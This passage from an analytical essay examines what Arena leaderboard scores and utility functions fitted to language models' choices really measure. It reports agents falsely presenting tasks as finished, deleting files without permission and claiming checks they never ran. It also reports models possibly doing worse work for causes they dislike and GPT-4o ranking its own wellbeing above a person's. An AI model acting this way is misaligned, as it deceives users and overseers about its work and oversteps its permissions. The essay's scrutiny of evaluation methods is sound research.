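In the same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score that put it in second place. The score came from a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had not released. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer, Arena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the battles for people to inspect. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well with Arena's voters.

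Both ranks could accurately reflect what voters liked. They are hard to reconcile as measures of capability, unless the released version could do far less than the experimental one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style, because Meta may have changed other things too, and choosing among 27 private variants may have added some luck. Still, 30 places is a very large difference between two versions of one model.

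Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) limits the leaderboard to models available to the general public. This stops a company from advertising the score of a version nobody can use, but the company can still tune the public version to voters' taste.

### When models know more than voters

*Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, came closer to the kind of test Borsboom's view calls for. They made answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Asking for a separate judgment of each quality, including accuracy, improved the language models' verdicts but not the crowd workers'. This suggests that the crowd workers often couldn't find factual errors even when looking for them.

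In July 2026, Arena examined how closely its own votes track factual accuracy. It broke the answers from about 130,000 text battles into separate claims and had AI search agents estimate the probability that each was true. By their estimates, about 87% of the claims were true. Answers averaged five claims each, so there were roughly two false claims for every three answers. Across models, preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation. Voters generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual.

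This is the most direct evidence against reading Arena's scores as a measure of correctness, but the factuality score also has limits. It averages over claims, so a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong publication date. An answer with two false claims out of 20 also scores higher than one with a single false claim out of five.

Arena now offers an optional ranking that combines the two signals. It fits one set of scores by minimising

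$$(1-w)\,\ell_{\text{votes}} + w\,\ell_{\text{facts}}$$

plus a small penalty on extreme scores. Each $\ell$ measures how badly the scores fit that kind of result, and $w$ is 25% by default. If only one answer makes claims that can be checked, it ties with the other when the claims are mostly true and loses when they are mostly false, so a model can't lose on facts by declining to make claims. The votes are supposed to penalise models that decline too often. No data could show that 25% is the right weight, because it depends on how much truth should count against appeal.

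Undetected errors become more important as models improve. Suppose A and B differ in correctness on 20% of prompts, and A is right every time. Voters notice half of B's errors and vote for A. In all other battles they go by style, and B wins 55% of those. A's overall win rate is

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.45 = 50.5\%$$

so A is just ahead. Now suppose B's errors become subtler, and voters notice only a quarter of them. A's win rate falls to 47.8%, and B takes the lead, although B still makes just as many errors and neither model's style has changed.

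This may be why Claude Fable 5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same score in November 2026. Another possible reason is that most visitors' prompts were too easy to need the better model.

Harder prompts would help with the second problem but not necessarily with the first. Arena has a separate ranking for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total, and reports that this ranking separates models more sharply. But the people who write these prompts are not necessarily experts, since a tenant can ask a difficult legal question because she doesn't know the answer.

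Votes are still informative about quality when an answer is easier to check than to produce. A voter who couldn't write a web page can see that a button doesn't work. She can also judge whether an explanation is clear to her, even if she knows little about the subject. When she votes on a legal argument or a medical dose that she can't check, her vote is evidence of how convincing the answer was.

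### Expert judges

Ideation Arena, the comparison of research proposals described above, has specialists judge instead of visitors. It gave 14 language models and five kinds of research agent the titles and abstracts of earlier papers on a topic and asked each system to propose a new method. Researchers who knew the field then compared the proposals without knowing which system wrote them, giving more than 6,000 verdicts.

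When two experts judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is hard to reconcile with that agreement rate. The ranking was much more stable. Rankings from random halves of the panel had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the full panel's ranking.

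Chen and colleagues tested 14 AI judges, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the experts on overall quality 72.6% of the time. They conclude from this that AI judges can't yet reproduce expert preferences. But the experts matched each other less often than that, so some of the AI judges' apparent errors must come from noise in the experts' own votes.

The experts judged novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality separately, so we can look for discriminant evidence, meaning evidence that the scales measure different things. Scores on the five scales all correlated above 0.95 with one another. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that one general reasoning ability underlies them all. It could equally be a halo effect, in which an expert who is impressed by a proposal rates it higher on every scale. Daring ideas are often harder to carry out, so we might expect novelty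 and feasibility scores to differ at least sometimes.

The study also lacks predictive evidence. To judge overall quality, experts chose the idea they would rather invest time in, which is a forecast, but the study ended before anyone had carried out the proposals. If researchers carried out some proposals from the top and bottom of the ranking, they would learn whether the experts had recognised good ideas or well-written ones.

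### Outcomes instead of votes

When an AI agent works for an hour on a spreadsheet, a user has more to go on than first impressions. Arena therefore left out pairwise votes when it launched its ranking of agents in June 2026. It assigns a model to each session at random and compares the outcomes of that model's sessions with the average across models. The ranking began with five signals:

- whether the user pressed a button to approve the result
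- whether the user praised the work more often than she complained
- whether the agent fixed mistakes that the user pointed out
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but it can't show that the signals measure quality. Several of them still depend on what users notice. Arena found that agents sometimes present a job as finished when part of it is undone, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the bluff may well press the approve button.

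Arena renamed its approval signal to "Task Completion" in November but still measures it the same way, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). The score measures how often users approved the work, which may be more often than agents completed it.

Signals that seem objective can also be flawed. The original score for fixing mistakes gave no credit to a model that made none, and a model that made many had more chances to pass. The score for recovering from failed commands excluded sessions in which every command worked. Arena corrected both in the autumn of 2026. It then retired the signal for calls to non-existent tools, because leading models now rarely make them.

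Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index in October 2026 to catch failures that users miss. Arena (2026) reports that the first version compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found agents deleting files without permission and claiming checks they never made. Since November, language models from several companies have reviewed every sampled session in full, and Arena counts a failure when most of them agree that one occurred. In one of its examples, a user asks for slides that include everything in her notes, and the agent includes seven of the eight points but doesn't mention the omission. The measured failure rates generally rose under the new method, while the order of the models stayed much the same.

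Relying on AI judges replaces the user's blind spots with the judges' own. Arena found in September that these judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Using judges from several companies reduces that bias, but a majority vote can't remove an error that all the judges make.

The landlord-letter service could more closely measure what its users want by asking them a month later whether the boiler works. Many tenants wouldn't reply, and some landlords would ignore even an excellent letter, so the service would need many cases to compare two models. But a well-presented letter would then count in a model's favor only if it helped get the boiler repaired.

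## What does a utility function fitted to a model's own choices show?

Construct validity is also a problem when the model makes the choices. A utility function fitted to a model's choices between outcomes can summarise them very well without showing that the model values anything.

### From 500 outcomes to one scale

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some involved the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others were about the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid strike. The researchers gave 23 language models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models had to reply with a single letter.

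Models sometimes favour one answer letter, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders. They usually asked each question ten times and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, too many to ask the model about. The researchers' program first asked about a random selection of pairs and fitted utilities to the answers. It then asked about pairs of outcomes that had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, and refitted the utilities. This reduces the number of questions needed, as adaptive pairing does with essays.

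The fit uses Thurstone's model, with a separate variance for each outcome:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of an outcome's utility. Mazeika and colleagues then tested the utilities on comparisons they had left out of the fitting. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model usually chose the outcome with the higher utility. They treat high accuracy as a sign of coherent preferences.

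### Larger models were more consistent

Accuracy rose with the models' scores on the MMLU exam, a measure of general ability. Circular preferences became rarer, falling below 1% of sets of three options for the largest models, compared with 25% for choices made at random. The utilities of different models became more alike, which the researchers think may be because the models learn from much of the same text.

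The researchers also tested whether the utilities behaved like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, in which a gamble's utility equals the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. They fitted utilities to gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each with that average. The typical gap was smaller in more capable models, including when models had to work out the probabilities themselves, for example by comparing a Democratic win in the 2028 US presidential election with wins by particular candidates.

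### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Some outcomes come in quantities, such as the number of people from a country whose lives are saved. For these, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

where $N$ is the number of lives and $X$ is the country. Two quantities with the same utility give an exchange rate. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

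These rates depend on how the model responds to numbers as well as on which people it favours. If $a$ is the same for both countries, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is

$$e^{(b_{\text{Japan}}-b_{\text{US}})/a}$$

The same exchange rate can come from a strong bias between countries, or from a weak bias in a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives. For example, if the denominator in the Thurstone formula is 1 and the exchange rate is ten to one, a model with $a$ = 0.5 chooses one Japanese life over one American life 88% of the time. If $a$ is 0.1, it does so only 59% of the time, but it also chooses ten American lives over one American life only 59% of the time.

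The wording of the question also makes the results harder to interpret. A model that compares "implied states of the world" might consider what it can infer from a piece of news, as well as the lives mentioned. For example, it might take a patient's survival in a poor country as a sign that good medical care is becoming more widely available. The researchers told critics that specifying that the people would otherwise die made little difference to the utilities. But they also reported that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

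They compared this to the difference between fast and slow thinking in people, and argued that a model's utilities can be meaningful even if they depend on how long it thinks. This defence is reasonable, but it means GPT-4o has no single exchange rate between American and Japanese lives. A developer would need to measure the rates with the same amount of reasoning as its product uses.

### A consistent ranking is not yet a set of values

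Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list can be represented by a utility function, whatever the ranking is based on. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rank possible donation recipients alphabetically, to check that they could follow ranking instructions. The models did this almost perfectly. If they had compared the names in pairs, a utility function would have fitted their answers very well, but it would have shown only that they could put names in alphabetical order. More capable models probably also make fewer mistakes when alphabetizing, so a better fit in larger models isn't specific to choices based on values.

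The gambles are a stricter test, which an alphabetical ranking would fail. But a model could pass it by rating how good each description sounds, since an even chance of getting something good or nothing sounds moderately good.

A utility function can also describe a role the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. One model can therefore produce very different utilities depending on whom it is playing, and the utilities it produces as a helpful assistant may also describe a character.

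Each alternative explanation calls for a different control:

| What might produce a good fit | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Associations in training text | Change the context so that a usually good outcome becomes bad | Choices change to match |
| Knowledge of what sounds good to people | Ask separately what most people would prefer | The model's own choices differ, and predict its behaviour better |
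| Forced choices between outcomes it ranks equally | Offer a neutral option | The preferences remain |
| A role | Change the role | The utilities stay the same |

The first control also applies to evidence from inside the models. Mazeika and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and found that they worked better in larger models. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* points out that a probe may detect only the type of task. If a model usually chooses maths problems, a probe that detects maths will predict its choices. If a new context then makes the model choose something else, the probe should still predict its choices only if it tracks how the model evaluates the tasks.

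There is good reason to take the second explanation seriously. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves, over many pairs. The model's choices helped predict the people's choices. GPT-5.4 will never live any of these lives, so the simplest explanation is that it has learned from people's writing what they want.

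### An application to education

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) used the same method to study GPT-5.1's preferences about teaching. A panel of experts helped develop 48 principles for educational AI. For each principle, Autenrieth wrote one scenario that followed it, one that was neutral and one that violated it. The 144 scenarios make 10,296 pairs, and GPT-5.1 judged every pair ten times, five in each order.

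Only 22 of 10,000 randomly chosen triads were circular, and the fitted utilities matched the model's usual choice in 92.8% of pairs. The 92.8% figure comes from the same pairs that Autenrieth used to fit the utilities, but overfitting is probably minor because the fit had fewer than 300 parameters.

A much simpler rule would fit nearly as well. Suppose a model always prefers scenarios that follow a principle to neutral ones, and neutral ones to violations, but picks at random between two scenarios of the same kind. Three scores, one for each kind, would then predict about 84% of its choices, and about 97% of triads would be transitive. GPT-5.1's figures were higher, so it also had fairly consistent preferences between scenarios of the same kind. But much of the fit comes from easy contrasts, such as the one between its favourite scenario, adapting material automatically for people with impaired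 vision, and its least favourite, presenting Western culture as superior.

Autenrieth also concludes that GPT-5.1 gives the highest priority to emotional aspects of learning, an area where the experts disagreed strongly. Scenarios on this theme won 60% of their comparisons on average, the highest average of any theme. But each theme includes scenarios that violate its principles. If a model gave a theme high priority, it would nearly always choose the scenarios that follow those principles and almost never the ones that violate them, so the theme's average would be close to 50%. The 60% may only mean that the violations in the emotional scenarios were mild.

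### What happens with a neutral option

Mazeika and colleagues' prompt had no option for indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed first. With $10,000 on offer it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. The researchers conclude that always choosing one letter is a strategy for expressing indifference. Ordinary position bias could produce the same answers, because a constant bias towards "A" has the most effect when two outcomes have nearly equal value. Under either explanation, averaging the two orders correctly gives a 50–50 split. Averaging also improved the fit for a wide range of models.

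If a model breaks ties by something that changes with the outcome, such as its associations with a country's name, averaging can't remove the effect. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested for this in *Randomness, Not Representation* by having GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale, GPT-4o had to favour one country in each pair, and its answers produced a hierarchy of countries. When the researchers added "No preference" as a fifth point, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

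This is strong evidence that GPT-4o doesn't endorse the hierarchy when it can avoid choosing. It doesn't show that the forced choices were random, because the researchers asked about each pair in both directions and random choices would have averaged out. Training may have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal without removing a weaker tendency that appears when it has to choose. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and didn't calculate exchange rates, so we can't tell from their results how large that tendency is.

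They found that smaller changes mattered too. Reversing the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were highly stable when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long software logs.

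These results are compatible. The variations that Mazeika and colleagues tried all kept the forced choice. A correlation across many different outcomes also depends mostly on large differences, such as that between a kayak and an asteroid strike, so it can stay high even if similar outcomes swap ranks. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a more demanding check, which changes how a choice between two treatment programmes is framed while keeping the outcomes equivalent.

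Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they ranked higher, then compared the answers with the models' choices in 3,000 described dilemmas. When models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the questions about values, they did so 48–100% of the time. Leaving out these neutral answers gave rankings closer to the models' forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7, which suggests that many of the forced answers about values were noise.

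When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Many models gave so few definite answers that the remaining choices could barely support a ranking, so the drop doesn't mean that their choices contradicted their values.

### Choices without consequences

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which economists infer from people's choices. Paul Samuelson introduced the revealed-preference approach in 1938. A shopper who buys tea when coffee costs the same goes home with only the tea. In experiments, economists often pick one of a participant's choices at random and carry it out, so that a careless answer can leave her worse off.

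Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly eliciting stated preferences. A model that chooses a kayak over $10 receives neither, so it would lose nothing by choosing the $10 instead.

Researchers often use "revealed preference" more loosely for language models. Mahajan and colleagues use it for choices in imaginary dilemmas. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would decide, then find the weights on different errors that best explain its decisions. For example, if a model recommends antibiotics when it thinks there is a 20% chance of infection, it acts as if missing an infection is at least four times as bad as giving unnecessary treatment. That ratio is useful to a hospital whether or not the model cares about patients, but the consequences of the decision fall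 on someone other than the model.

Another approach is to offer a model tasks instead of imaginary outcomes. *do llms have stable preferences* fits a Bradley-Terry model to choices between tasks and includes an opt-out option whose score is fixed at zero. This makes the zero point meaningful, because the model would usually rather avoid a task with a negative score. If the model also had to do the task it picked, its choice would have at least one consequence for it.

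### Do the utilities predict what models do?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities affect behaviour by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore carry over from single-letter answers to free text, but the test covered only stated choices, not actions.

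Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested behaviour closer to ordinary use. They measured five models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, then asked the models in separate conversations which recipient a user should support. The preferences closely predicted this advice, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked lower.

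The questions "which do you prefer?" and "which should I support?" are similar, so the close match is less surprising than it looks. The researchers therefore also told models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient. Two models were more accurate for preferred recipients, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear effect. The differences were under one percentage point. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect, but they had too little data to detect a small one.

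*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preferences fitted to a model's survey-style choices to predict what it will do in the final round of strategic games, where no later moves can affect its decision. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would win for itself.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) is the most direct test of whether models work for what they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: religions, animals, countries and political policies. All 28 fits passed their threshold of 85% held-out accuracy, averaging 94.4%.

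They then entered the models in imaginary competitions for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. In one, a sponsor would save 60 giant pandas if the model's essay on bicycle lanes won. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of the model's ranking in one and the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges, who didn't see the outcomes, decided which piece was better.

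| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a maximum effort, or none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

High-utility outcomes made no reliable difference for any model on any task. The other comparisons show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell. A larger gap in utility didn't help in general, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The interval is consistent with a small average effect, but not one nearly as large as the effect of asking for more effort.

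*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, reports one exception. The high-utility side won more often when the gap was widest. This effect came entirely from the political policies, probably because models did worse work for policies they ranked very low. Together with the result for harmful outcomes, this suggests that models may sometimes put less effort into causes they reject, even if they don't try harder for causes they favour.

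### How much the null result proves

One reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the competitions were fake. The researchers replied that harmful outcomes did change the models' work in the same kind of prompt, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. This is a fair answer for these seven models, but it may not hold for newer ones, which are often better at recognising tests. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost.

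The experiment also had no human comparison. A professional translator may care about pandas and still translate just as carefully when the fee goes to a cause she dislikes. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to do good work whatever is at stake. Equal effort is therefore evidence against preferences that work as incentives, but not against every kind of preference. A stronger test would let a model give up something, such as a better chance of completing its own task, to bring about an outcome it ranks highly.

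Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences found in this way are not necessarily a safety concern. The post's stronger claim, that they are "likely not a safety concern", is too reassuring. In Slama and colleagues' study, preferences that had little or no effect on the quality of models' work strongly predicted which organisations the models told users to support. Even if a chatbot doesn't want anything, charities lose money when it consistently steers donations away from them according to a ranking that nobody chose.
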